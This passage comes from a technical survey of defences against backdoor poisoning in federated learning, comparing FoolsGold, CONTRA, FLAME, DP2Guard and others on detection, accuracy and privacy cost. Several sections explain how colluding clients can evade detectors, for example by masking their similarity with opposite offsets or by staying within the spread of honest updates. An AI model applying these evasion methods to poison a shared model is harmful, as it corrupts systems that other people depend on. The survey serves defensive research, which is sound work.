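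### Looking for coordination instead of distance

FoolsGold, the third defence they tested, looks for clients that are too alike, whereas defences usually look for clients that differ from the majority. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* against an attacker who joins under many false identities. If honest clients have different data, close similarity suggests coordination. FoolsGold does not need malicious clients to be a minority, and a lone hospital with a rare disease is safe because no other client resembles it.

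Fung and colleagues showed why it is risky for a defence to assume a limit on the number of attackers. They gave each of ten honest clients images of a different digit. The attack success rate was 36% with one malicious client that relabelled 1s as 7s and 96% with two, because only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), they point out that Multi-Krum fails once an attacker controls more than f clients, the maximum it allows for.

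FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over the rounds, because a single update depends heavily on which records the client happened to draw. It then compares the totals by cosine similarity and reduces the influence of clients that closely resemble another client. In the hospital example, each of the eight hospitals has an exact twin, so this rule would neither single out G and H nor clear them. FoolsGold works best when honest clients have very different data, and it can reduce the influence of honest clients whose data are similar.

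CONTRA uses the same sign but softens the penalty. For each client j, the server adds up the last-layer updates into a total G_j and averages the client's k highest similarities to other clients:

$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T_j}\cos(G_i,G_j)$$

T_j is the set of the k clients most similar to client j, and τ_j is the mean of j's similarities to them. The server chooses k from its estimate of the number of attackers. It weights j's updates by 1 − τ_j, divided by the largest value of 1 − τ in the round. Suppose k = 2. A malicious client with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 has a τ of 0.8, so 1 − τ is 0.2. An honest client with similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 has a τ of 0.3, so 1 − τ is 0.7. If 0.7 is the largest value in the round, the two clients' weights are 0.29 and 1. A further step widens this gap.

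CONTRA also gives each client a reputation, which starts at 1. On the image datasets, the reputation falls by 0.1 whenever τ exceeds a threshold and rises by 0.1 otherwise. The server prefers clients with a good reputation when it selects participants for the next round, so a client whose τ keeps exceeding the threshold takes part less often.

Awan and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 33% malicious clients:

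| α | FoolsGold: accuracy | FoolsGold: attack success | CONTRA: accuracy | CONTRA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69.3% | 5.6% | 72.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 77.2% | 2.2% | 80.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 3.1% | 83.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 3.5% | 83.9% | 0.8% |
| 1000 | 78.6% | 3.4% | 83.2% | 1.7% |

FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks. Its main failing was lower accuracy, which Awan and colleagues attribute to penalties on honest clients. CONTRA stopped more attacks and was more accurate at every α, but it still lost accuracy when more clients took part in each round. At α = 1000, its accuracy fell from 83% with ten clients per round to 78% with 40, because each round included more honest clients with similar data.

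Awan and colleagues report neither detection rates nor false alarms, so we don't know how many honest clients CONTRA penalised. They give only one accuracy without an attack, 90%, and don't state the α used for it. The 73% at α = 0.05 could therefore reflect the loss of honest clients' updates or the difficulty of training on such uneven data.

### Attackers who do not look alike

CONTRA is weaker against a lone attacker. With one malicious client instead of 20, the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4% and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. Awan and colleagues brought the success rate back down to 2.7% by adding Multi-Krum. But Multi-Krum removes outliers, so adding it again risks excluding the hospital with unusual data.

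Several attackers can also disguise the similarity of their updates. Suppose two malicious clients both want to submit (1, 0). One adds (0, 3) and the other subtracts it, so they submit (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity between their updates falls from 1 to −0.8, but the sum is still (2, 0). Awan and colleagues describe this attack and leave a defence to future work. The attack works best when the disguise is in parameters that matter little to the model, and Fung and colleagues suggest giving such parameters less weight in the comparison. In this example, the disguise also makes each update about three times as long, which a check on length might catch.

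Attackers may evade detection without disguising their updates if their data differ from one another's. A client's ordinary records also shape its update, so two attackers with the same goal but different mixes of labels can submit quite different last layers. In their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues describe FoolsGold as protecting only against "clones", malicious clients that train on identical data.

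### The 2025 reassessment

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine backdoor defences on six datasets in *Breaking the Illusion*. They simulated six kinds of uneven data by varying the labels each client held, the number of records it held, or the noise in its images. They also used handwriting grouped by writer and loan records grouped by US state. By default, 25 of 100 clients took part in each round, and 30% of participants were malicious and poisoned a fifth of their data. Each attacker planted only part of the trigger. A defence counted as successful if it reduced the attack success rate below 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 3 points.

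Uneven labels weakened the defences most. FoolsGold worked when clients differed only in image noise or number of records, but attack success exceeded 92% when their labels differed, because the attackers no longer resembled one another. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server trains on its own clean data, typically detected only 45% to 55% of malicious clients. FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, succeeded in most settings but failed at α = 0.1. Image noise made little difference to any of the defences.

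No defence succeeded in every test, and small changes could reverse a result. When each client held two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FoolsGold failed against attackers who poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded against those who poisoned 40% or 50%. Nearly every defence failed on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but 4.5 times as many images.

The ranking changed completely in an extreme test where each honest client held a single class and the attackers all mislabelled the same kind of unusual image. FoolsGold was the only defence that worked, because the honest clients had nothing in common while the attackers were nearly identical. Two other defences rated the malicious clients better behaved than the honest ones. Ye and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat FoolsGold here by adding random noise to its updates, but they did not test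 this.

They conclude that every such defence must fail once data are uneven enough, and that better detectors can help only marginally. Their experiments support the weaker claim that all nine existing defences fail under some conditions. The 20% limit also makes a gradual loss of protection look sudden, since a defence counts as successful when the attack success rate is 19% and as failed when it is 21%. They still recommend FreqFed, FLShield and FLAME, three of the nine, for mildly uneven data.

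Other recent work supports the general finding. *BackDFL* (2026) compares defences in networks where clients exchange updates without a central server. Multi-Krum was among the best defences on even data but one of the two that deteriorated most on uneven data. Exact limits are harder to trust. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection, results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting values, and attack success did not change steadily with α. One defence had a large advantage in three runs, but the advantage disappeared when the author used six.

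### What three newer detectors assume

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, advises servers to filter more cautiously when data are uneven, and adds that strongly uneven data may require a trusted signal. Three recent detectors make different extra assumptions to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that nobody attacks during the first rounds and uses them to learn what honest updates look like. The server compares last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters with k-means and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in the larger, denser cluster. After these rounds, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if |s − μ|/σ is below a threshold.

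The GShield experiments tested label flipping with 50 clients, α = 0.5 and up to 25% malicious clients, and measured the share of records in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly. On a dataset of darknet traffic, with five attack-free rounds and 25% malicious clients, this share was 77% with GShield and below 1% with four other defences, including Krum. The gap was much smaller on photographs of clothing, where GShield reached 92% and the best alternative 89%. A longer attack-free period did not reliably help, as the darknet figure was only 62% with 15 rounds.

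The attack-free period solves only part of the problem in the hospital example. All eight hospitals are honest in this period, but k-means still splits them, so GShield learns its profile from A to F alone and would reject G and H as outliers for the rest of training. Sameera and colleagues also leave adaptive or colluding attackers to future work.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two honest clients. It reduces the updates to two dimensions with PCA and groups them with DBSCAN, which links points within a set radius of one another. The server uses the distances between the known honest clients to set the radius, and uses the same clients to identify which cluster to trust. Because honest clients with unusual data may fall outside this cluster, a small neural network generates artificial points around its edge. If these points bridge the gap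 to an outlier, a second round of clustering adds it to the cluster. The server discards the artificial points before averaging.

This lets EnCAgg work even when most clients are malicious. With 60% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy between 80% and 82% under three attacks. Among the alternatives, FLTrust reached 79% against one attack, and every other result was about 20% or lower. Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the method and hides the harmful part of an update in the dimensions that PCA discards. Against this attacker, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. No alternative exceeded 77% in the 60% case.

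These attacks mostly aimed to ruin the model in general, so the results provide little evidence about label flipping or backdoors. The evidence on unusual honest clients is also limited. The settings for the image datasets don't specify how uneven the data is, and removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a news recommendation test. If both known clients were ordinary hospitals, G and H could still be too far away for the bridge to reach.

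*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) assumes that honest clients behave consistently over time and outnumber the attackers. Like FoolsGold, it looks for coordination, and it treats the cluster whose members are more alike as suspicious. It also compares each client's update with a running average of that client's earlier updates, which could protect a specialist hospital whose updates are unusual but consistent from round to round. Finally, if the remaining clients disagree too much about which direction a parameter should move, the server reverses the change to that parameter.

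With 30% malicious clients and data divided evenly among clients, attack success was 3.6% on clothing images and 4.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.5% and 71.3% for FoolsGold. On a harder dataset with α = 0.7, attack success was 7%, compared with 43% for FoolsGold. The protection weakened as the data became more uneven. At α = 0.5, attack success on clothing images reached 20.1%, just over the limit that Ye and colleagues set for a successful defence.

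The detector may also contribute less than the safeguard. With 10% malicious clients, the attack success rate on clothing images was 1.3% with the safeguard alone and 2.3% with the full system. Tabassum and Wu also tested an adaptive attacker who added noise to poisoned updates, attacked in every round and used several triggers. The success rate stayed below 5%, but they ran this test on evenly divided data and do not report how much noise the attacker added.

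### The server reads every update

All these detectors analyze updates that the server can read. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold requires clients not to use secure aggregation. FoolsGold, CONTRA and STAR-FL also need to link each client's updates across rounds. Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with differential privacy and found that it still outperformed the alternatives, but they don't report ε, so the strength of the privacy protection is unknown.

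Clients with unusual data have the most to lose from this. In the hospital example, the server knows that the model starts with a probability of 1/3 for the rare disease and receives a gradient of −0.47 from G. Subtracting the gradient from the probability gives 0.33 + 0.47 = 0.80, the exact share of G's records that are cases of the rare disease.

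## FLAME: clustering updates that the servers cannot read

CONTRA and its successors work only if the server can read every client's update. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) presents a backdoor defence that can also run on updates split between two servers, neither of which can read them. FLAME rejects updates that point in unusual directions, shortens long ones and adds noise to the average.

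### Filtering, clipping and noise

FLAME needs more than half of the clients to be honest. Its threat model otherwise assumes strong attackers, who control their clients' software completely and know how the defence works.

In each round, client i trains the current model G and submits its own version, W_i. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

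Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a small distance means that two updates point in a similar direction. The server passes these distances to HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, and sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients (n/2 + 1). Only one cluster can be that large, and the honest majority should form it. FLAME rejects all other clients as outliers. This step is meant to exclude clients whose updates point in a different direction from the honest ones because they are heavily poisoned.

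Random updates can cause Auror's two-cluster k-means to group updates wrongly, which helps other attackers avoid detection. This doesn't work against FLAME, because it has no fixed number of clusters and treats every update outside the majority as an outlier.

Cosine distance ignores length, so a client could still submit a very long update in an ordinary direction. FLAME therefore measures how far each client moved from the current model, e_i = ‖W_i − G‖, and takes the median S of these lengths. It shortens any surviving update that is longer than S:

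$$W_i^{c} = G + (W_i - G)\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{e_i}\right)$$

The median includes the rejected clients. As long as most clients are honest, S stays within the range of honest lengths. S also shrinks during training, because honest updates get shorter as the model converges. In tests on network traffic from smart-home devices, Nguyen and colleagues found that the median avoided the failures of two fixed limits. A limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy to 0%. With a limit of 10, the backdoor always succeeded once attackers poisoned at least 35% of their data.

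Finally, the server averages the L surviving updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} W_i^{c} + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The noise is meant to remove what is left of the backdoor when malicious updates resemble honest ones in both direction and length.

### A round with five clients

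Suppose five clients submit these updates to a model with two parameters:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine distance from A | Cosine distance from B | After filtering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0.04 | (3, 4) |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.04 | 0 | (4, 3) |
| C | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (3, 3) |
| D | (12, 16) | 20 | 0 | 0.04 | (3, 4) |
| E | (4, −3) | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | rejected |

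The minimum cluster size is three. A to D are within 0.04 of one another, while E is at least 0.72 from each of them, so HDBSCAN keeps A to D and FLAME rejects E. The median length is 5. D's update is four times as long, so FLAME scales it down to a quarter of its length, (3, 4). The average of the four remaining updates is then (3.25, 3.5), compared with (5.2, 4.6) for all five clients without a defence. With λ = 0.01, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.05.

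The example compares updates, W_i − G, whereas the published formula compares whole models. The difference matters because Nguyen and colleagues' argument that attackers can't change the angle by scaling up an update holds only when updates are compared. If G is (10, 0), the updates (0, 1) and (0, 10) point the same way, but the resulting models, (10, 1) and (10, 10), are 39 degrees apart.

### How much the noise can do

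The noise formula comes from differential privacy. If changing some training records hardly changes the model, poisoned records can't have much effect either. Nguyen and colleagues give a proof for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

FLAME's settings give an ε of 3,705 for images, 395 for device traffic and 4,191 for text, which are so large that the formal guarantee is meaningless. In practice, λ is a tuning parameter, set to 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for device traffic.

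This noise is small for each parameter but large overall. The image model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the noise vector's length is about 0.001 × √2,700,000 × S, or 1.6 S, which is longer than any clipped update. In any one direction, including the backdoor's, the noise is typically only 0.001 S, so it can't simply cancel a malicious update that survives. Any protection has to come from disturbing the model as a whole.

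In one experiment on device traffic, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. With noise as the only defence, completely removing the backdoor required a σ of 0.1 and reduced accuracy to 54%. After filtering and clipping, a σ of 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%.

The server adds this noise after averaging, so the noise does not hide any client's update from the server. The 2026 test of six defences included FLAME with clients adding noise themselves.

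### Multiplying numbers that nobody can read

In the private version of FLAME, clients secret-share their updates between two non-colluding servers, which use secure two-party computation to work on the shares. Addition is easy because each server adds the shares it holds. Cosine distances also require multiplication, and the servers must exchange messages to do that.

A standard method uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all of which the servers hold only as shares. To multiply two hidden numbers x and y, the servers reveal u = x − a and v = y − b to each other. These look random because a and b are random. The product is then

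$$xy = c + ub + va + uv$$

Both servers know u and v, so each can compute its own share of the right-hand side. Suppose x = 2, y = 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 20. If a = 7 and b = 16, then c is 112, or 12 modulo 20. The servers see u = 15 and v = 7. The formula gives 12 + 240 + 49 + 105 = 406, which is 6 modulo 20. Each server holds only one share of this 6, so neither can read it.

The computation is large because it is repeated for every pair of clients. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and each pair requires one multiplication per parameter. For a language model with 20 million parameters, that is about 99 billion multiplications per round.

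Clustering would add to the overhead, because HDBSCAN first builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with the simpler DBSCAN and chose the radius by binary search. The change hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the private version rejected every malicious client, whereas the original had let some through.

Neither server can recover an update from its own shares, but the servers learn the new average, which may reveal something about the clients' data. They may also learn it before the noise is added, because Nguyen and colleagues list distances, clustering, clipping and averaging as the steps they converted to secure computation, but not adding noise. A server that adds the noise itself would also need to know the median length S. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the servers learn which clients were rejected.

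### Six hours per round

With 100 clients and the language model, the private version took 22,082 seconds per round, or about six hours, on two servers with a fast local connection. In the tests, secure computation was up to 1,000 times slower than the ordinary version. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often offline and the servers must wait for them anyway. But training takes many rounds. For *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a similar language model for 5,000 rounds before starting their attacks. At six hours each, those rounds would take about three and a half years.

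Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for communication. Yordanov (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis, measured it in a new implementation that also protects against a server that breaks the protocol. These are the results for a small model with 100,000 parameters:

| Clients | Time per round | Data sent | Data sent for cosine distances |
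|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 s | 385 MB | 320 MB |
| 30 | 24 s | 3,054 MB | 2,881 MB |
| 50 | 55 s | 8,289 MB | 8,002 MB |

The data sent for cosine distances grows with the square of the number of clients. At the same rate, 100 clients and 20 million parameters would require about 6.4 terabytes per round. Yordanov ran the tests on one computer with a simulated network and left out all preprocessing except generating the noise, so a real deployment would probably require more resources.

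Yordanov also tried revealing the lengths and cosine distances to the servers. With 50 clients, this saved only 3% of the time and 2% of the data, because the servers still had to compute the distances securely. But the servers would learn which clients have similar data, and a server that colluded with one client could also compare that client's update with everyone else's. Yordanov concludes that the saving does not justify revealing this information.

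*FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and FLAME co-author Schneider, replaces cosine distance with Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two updates differ, which is much easier to compute on shares. Its servers add the noise within the secure computation and never learn which clients they rejected, or how many. However, the filter rejects a client only if its total distance from the others is more than two standard deviations from the mean. At most a quarter of any set of numbers can be that far from the mean, so FLiPD could never reject all the attackers if they made up 40% of the clients.

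### FLVoogd: density clustering without division

*FLVoogd* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also clusters updates by density under secure computation, but avoids division and square roots, which are slow on shares. Each client divides its update by its length before splitting it into shares, and shares the length separately. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The method relies on clients to do the division honestly, and the published server algorithm doesn't check that they do.

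FLVoogd runs DBSCAN with the same minimum of just over half the clients. It does not use the cosine distance between two clients directly, but compares their distances to everyone:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_u (M_{iu} - M_{ju})^2$$

M_iu is the cosine distance between clients i and u. The new measure treats two clients as close if they are at similar distances from all the others, which widens the gap between groups. In the five-client example, A is 25 times as far from E as from B by cosine distance, and 50 times as far by the new measure. The servers set DBSCAN's radius to the average of the clients' median distances, so nobody has to tune it.

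Clients that pass the first test go through it again with only their last-layer updates, which reveal more about the labels in their data. The servers learn which clients passed the first test because they need to know whose last layers to compare. They then clip the updates that remain after both tests, average them and add noise.

Tian and colleagues report that the filter rejected malicious updates in most scenarios. In a master's thesis also called *FLVoogd*, Tian (2022) acknowledges that the method does not suit highly uneven data and that attackers may still be able to reconstruct typical examples of a class. *MUDGUARD* (2022), another system that clusters under secure computation, also uses DBSCAN because it usually requires less computation than HDBSCAN.

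### FLAME's own tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against several published backdoor attacks:

| Attack | Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates made to resemble honest ones | Reddit comments | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Same | Device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
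| Trigger divided among clients | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Rare images as triggers | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Updates kept close to the current model | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Accuracy on Reddit comments is low because predicting the next word is hard, and the model reached only 22.7% even without an attack. Auror failed to stop the first attack, which had a 100% success rate on all three datasets.

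FLAME's filter was much less accurate than these results suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 22% on Reddit, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on device traffic, but this is the share of rejected clients that were malicious, not the detection rate. On Reddit, the filter rejected every malicious client, along with 3.5 honest clients for each one. On CIFAR-10, 14% of the accepted updates were malicious, and FLAME had to rely on clipping and noise to limit their effect.

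Three of the tests involved attackers who adapted to FLAME. In the first, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and planted up to eight backdoors at once. None of the backdoors worked, and 95% of the rejected clients were malicious. In another, attackers added noise to their updates to disguise them, but this also failed.

In the remaining, harder test, each of 80 malicious clients, out of 200, poisoned a random share of its data between 5% and 20%, which closed the gap between malicious and honest updates. With the filter alone, the attack succeeded every time. None of the rejected clients were malicious, and only a third of the accepted ones were honest. These figures imply that the filter accepted all 80 attackers and about 40 honest clients, and rejected the other 80 honest ones. When clipping and noise were added, attack success fell to 0% and accuracy was 100%, even though the filter still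 caught hardly any attackers.

The filter also missed malicious clients when data was very uneven, but attack success stayed at 0% and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point. However, these results come from a single round near the end of training, so they don't show what happens if FLAME rejects the same honest clients from the start. In the earlier example of eight hospitals, FLAME would keep the six ordinary hospitals and reject both specialist centres in every round, just as k-means did.

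### Staying within the honest spread

In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether attackers could defeat FLAME by optimising their updates to pass its checks. They also attacked FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update, and MDAM, which averages each client's gradients over time and keeps the group of clients whose averages are closest together.

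Fewer than half of the clients were malicious, and the malicious clients could collude. Against FLAME and MDAM, the best-informed attackers knew the defence and could see honest clients' gradients. Others did not know which defence the server used. Attackers who could not see honest gradients estimated them by training on their own clean data. Against FLDetector, the attackers knew neither the defence nor the honest gradients.

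Yang and colleagues report that their targeted attacks succeeded against all three defences, whereas an earlier untargeted attack had failed completely. They found that attackers were highly effective even without knowing the defence, and could do better with more knowledge.

Any test based on distance has this weakness, because honest clients' updates differ from one another and the server has to tolerate at least that much difference. In the five-client example, A and B are 0.04 apart. If a malicious update is within 0.04 of every honest one, a limit strict enough to reject it could also reject A or B. Uneven data spreads the honest updates further apart, so a malicious update can be further from them without being rejected.

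An update can carry a backdoor even if its cosine distance from honest updates is small. Two updates with a distance of 0.04 have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the component of one at right angles to the other is 28% of its length (√(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28). Honest clients' deviations mostly point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. If malicious clients all deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up, and they can repeat this every round.

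Clipping doesn't help against an update of ordinary length, so FLAME must rely on its noise there. Yang and colleagues describe FLAME as clipping and filtering followed by averaging, and don't mention noise. If their experiments also left it out, they tested a weaker defence than the one Nguyen and colleagues proposed. Another group had earlier claimed that its attack bypassed FLAME, but it had implemented only the clustering. It corrected the claim after Nguyen and colleagues pointed this out.

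### FLAME in the BackFed benchmark

Dao and colleagues found that FLAME could fail even against attackers who knew nothing about the defence or the other clients. In their main test on CIFAR-10, 10% of 100 clients were malicious, and the server chose ten clients at random each round. The data was moderately uneven (α = 0.5). The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, with success averaged over the last 30:

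| Attack | Detection rate | Attack success, FLAME | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger at every malicious client | 11.5% | 84.2% | 58.2% |
| Trigger divided among clients | 35.6% | 49.6% | 37.8% |
| Rare images as triggers | 7.0% | 58.0% | 46.6% |
| A3FL, which optimises the trigger | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| IBA, which trains a model to generate triggers | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |

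FLAME did not reduce the success of any attack, and it made four of them more successful, probably because it rejected so many honest clients. In rounds without an attacker, it rejected 39.3% of clients. That is close to the 40% it would reject if it always kept only six of the ten clients in a round, the smallest cluster it allows. If one of the ten clients is malicious and FLAME rejects four honest ones, the attacker's share of the average rises from 10% to 17%.

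Rejecting 39% of clients at random would catch about 39% of the attackers. FLAME caught far fewer in four of the five attacks, so malicious updates were closer to the centre of the group than many honest ones. Multi-Krum detected between 82% and 85% of malicious updates, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round.

FLAME did better on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, with 30 clients per round. It detected 63% to 79% of malicious updates in three of the attacks, but only 7% with rare images and 1% with IBA. At most 15% of the clients it rejected were malicious.

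These results conflict with the 2025 reassessment of nine defences by Ye and colleagues, which recommended FLAME for mildly uneven data. Differences in set-up may explain some of the conflict. Ye and colleagues had more clients per round and divided the trigger among the attackers, and FLAME detected divided-trigger attacks most often in both of BackFed's image tests. Implementation may also explain some of the gap. Dao and colleagues warn that their code may contain errors and that HDBSCAN is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size.

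## DPFLA and DP2Guard: clustering gradients under removable masks

The private version of FLAME is slow because two servers must compute every cosine distance on shares. A faster option is to mask the gradients while preserving the differences between them, run the detector directly on the masked gradients, and remove the masks afterwards. *DPFLA* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this with one server, and *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) does it with two. Both detectors use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the clients' gradients differ most.

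### The main direction of disagreement

To apply the method, a server places the gradients of N clients side by side as the columns of a matrix and subtracts their mean from each. Singular value decomposition then writes this matrix G as a product of three others:

$$G = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of model parameters. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure how much the clients vary along each direction, from most to least. V gives each client's position along these directions. On centred data, this amounts to PCA.

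In the following example, clients A to D are honest, and E and F are malicious. The last column gives each client's median cosine similarity to the other five, which DP2Guard also uses.

| Clients | Gradient | Gradient minus the mean (1, 0) | Squared position along the main direction | Median cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.6 |
| B and D | (3, −1) | (2, −1) | 4 | 0.6 |
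| E and F | (−3, 0) | (−4, 0) | 16 | −0.89 |

The squared positions of the six clients add up to 48 along the first parameter and 4 along the second, so the first parameter is the main direction. E and F have the highest scores on it, although their gradients are no longer than the other clients'.

Coordinated attackers show up here because their deviations add up. If a share f of the clients all deviate from the honest ones by the same distance D, they lie (1 − f)D from the mean and the honest clients lie fD from it. The squares along this direction add up to

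$$N f(1-f)D^2$$

With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and D = 1, the total is 16. Honest clients may also each deviate by a distance of 1, but if their deviations point in random directions across 1,000 parameters, together they add only about 0.1 along any given direction. A lone attacker contributes about 1, and chance alignments among the honest clients can exceed that.

The formula also shows when the method fails. A malicious client's squared position is ((1 − f)/f)² times an honest client's, a ratio of 81 when 10% of clients are malicious but only 2.25 when 40% are. Honest minorities stand out in the same way, so in the earlier example of eight hospitals, the two rare-disease centres would score nine times as high as the other six.

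### Masks that keep the directions and masks that destroy them

A server can mask the gradients by rotating them all in the same way, which leaves these scores unchanged. A rotation multiplies each gradient by an orthogonal matrix P, for which PᵀP is the identity matrix, so (Px)·(Py) = x·y and every length and angle stays the same. Rotating the example by 90 degrees turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3) and (−3, 0) into (0, −3). The main direction now lies along the second parameter's axis, but E and F still score 16 and the others 4.

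Chai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data*, used removable masks so that organisations could analyse their combined data. They mask a data matrix X as PXQ, where P and Q are random orthogonal matrices. They prove that the masked matrix has the same singular values as X and that its singular vectors are rotated copies of the originals, so anyone who knows the masks can undo the rotation. On MNIST, the result differed from an unmasked calculation by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with an error of 0.09 for a method that added permanent noise for differential privacy (ε = 0.1).

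A detector can use only P, the half of this construction that mixes the parameters. Q mixes the columns, and in a detector each column belongs to one client. After masking with Q, the server could still detect that an unusual group exists but could not identify which clients are in it.

A full rotation is also impractical for large models, since a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Chai and colleagues therefore rotate the parameters in separate blocks, but small blocks give less protection. When an attacker knew that the blocks had size 10, its reconstruction of MNIST had a correlation of 0.32 with the real data, compared with 0.13 for random guesses. With blocks of size 1,000, the attack did no better than guessing.

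Other masks change the directions. *Global Outlier Detection in a Federated Learning Setting with Isolation Forest* (2024) points out that rotation preserves singular values but uneven scaling does not. In the six-client example, scaling the second parameter by ten would make it the main direction. Clients A to D would then score 100 each, and E and F would score 0, so the detector would flag the wrong clients.

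Independent additive masks, like those used in secure aggregation, completely hide the gradients' directions. In *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), an administrator gives each data holder a random mask, chosen so that the masks sum to a small amount of noise. By contrast, adding the same vector to every gradient hides nothing from a detector, because subtracting the mean removes that vector.

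### DPFLA and the colluding client

DPFLA combines removable masks with singular value decomposition. The server decomposes the matrix of masked gradients and clusters the clients in a few dimensions. It excludes those it identifies as malicious from later rounds, so an honest client flagged by mistake loses its future contributions as well as its current one.

Han and colleagues object that DPFLA depends on its single server not colluding with any client. When they tried to reconstruct training images from gradients, the images were recognisable if the server colluded with one client. They were promoting a rival system, but masks made by rotation would have the same weakness if all clients use the same P, because any client could give P to the server, which could then undo the rotation for everyone.

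The assumption that no client reveals a mask is hard to defend in a system built to catch malicious clients, because such a system already assumes that some clients may poison the model. Rotation also leaves the gradients' lengths and the angles between them visible, so even without collusion, the server would learn which clients have similar gradients and probably similar data.

### How DP2Guard processes a round

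Han and colleagues designed DP2Guard for industrial devices without the resources for heavy encryption. They assume that at most half of the clients are malicious and that the two servers are honest but curious and don't collude.

Each client splits its gradient g into two shares that add up to g. It then draws a new random mask r, sends the first share plus r to the first server, and sends the second share minus r to the second server. If the shares are already random, the mask adds little, because the two masked shares are another random pair with the same sum. Clients don't need to agree on keys with one another.

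Each server subtracts the mean of the masked shares it received from every one of them. The first server forwards its results to the second, which adds the two halves for each client. The masks cancel, leaving the client's gradient minus the mean gradient of all clients. From these centred gradients ĝ, the second server computes two features for client i:

$$s_i = (\hat g_i\cdot u)^2, \qquad c_i = \operatorname{median}_{j\ne i}\,\cos(\hat g_i,\hat g_j)$$

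Here u is the main direction. The spectral score s measures how far the client lies along u, and c measures how well the client agrees with the others. Since c is a median, a few colluding clients can't raise it.

K-means divides the clients into two clusters by these features. The server rejects the smaller cluster if the distance between the two centres is at least α times the average distance of clients from their own centre. Otherwise it accepts all clients. The pseudocode instead uses Mean Shift, a clustering method that does not fix the number of clusters in advance, and keeps the largest cluster without checking the distance.

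The second server also keeps a trust score for each client:

$$\text{Trust}_i^{(t)} = \beta\,\text{Trust}_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{1+\text{Dis}_i^{(t)}}$$

Dis is the distance from the client's features to the centre of the accepted cluster in round t, and β is 0.7 by default. Each server averages its masked shares with weights proportional to trust. The second server publishes its average and the weights on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. The first server adds its own average, which cancels the masks again, and publishes the result for the next round.

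### Scales, thresholds and leftover weight

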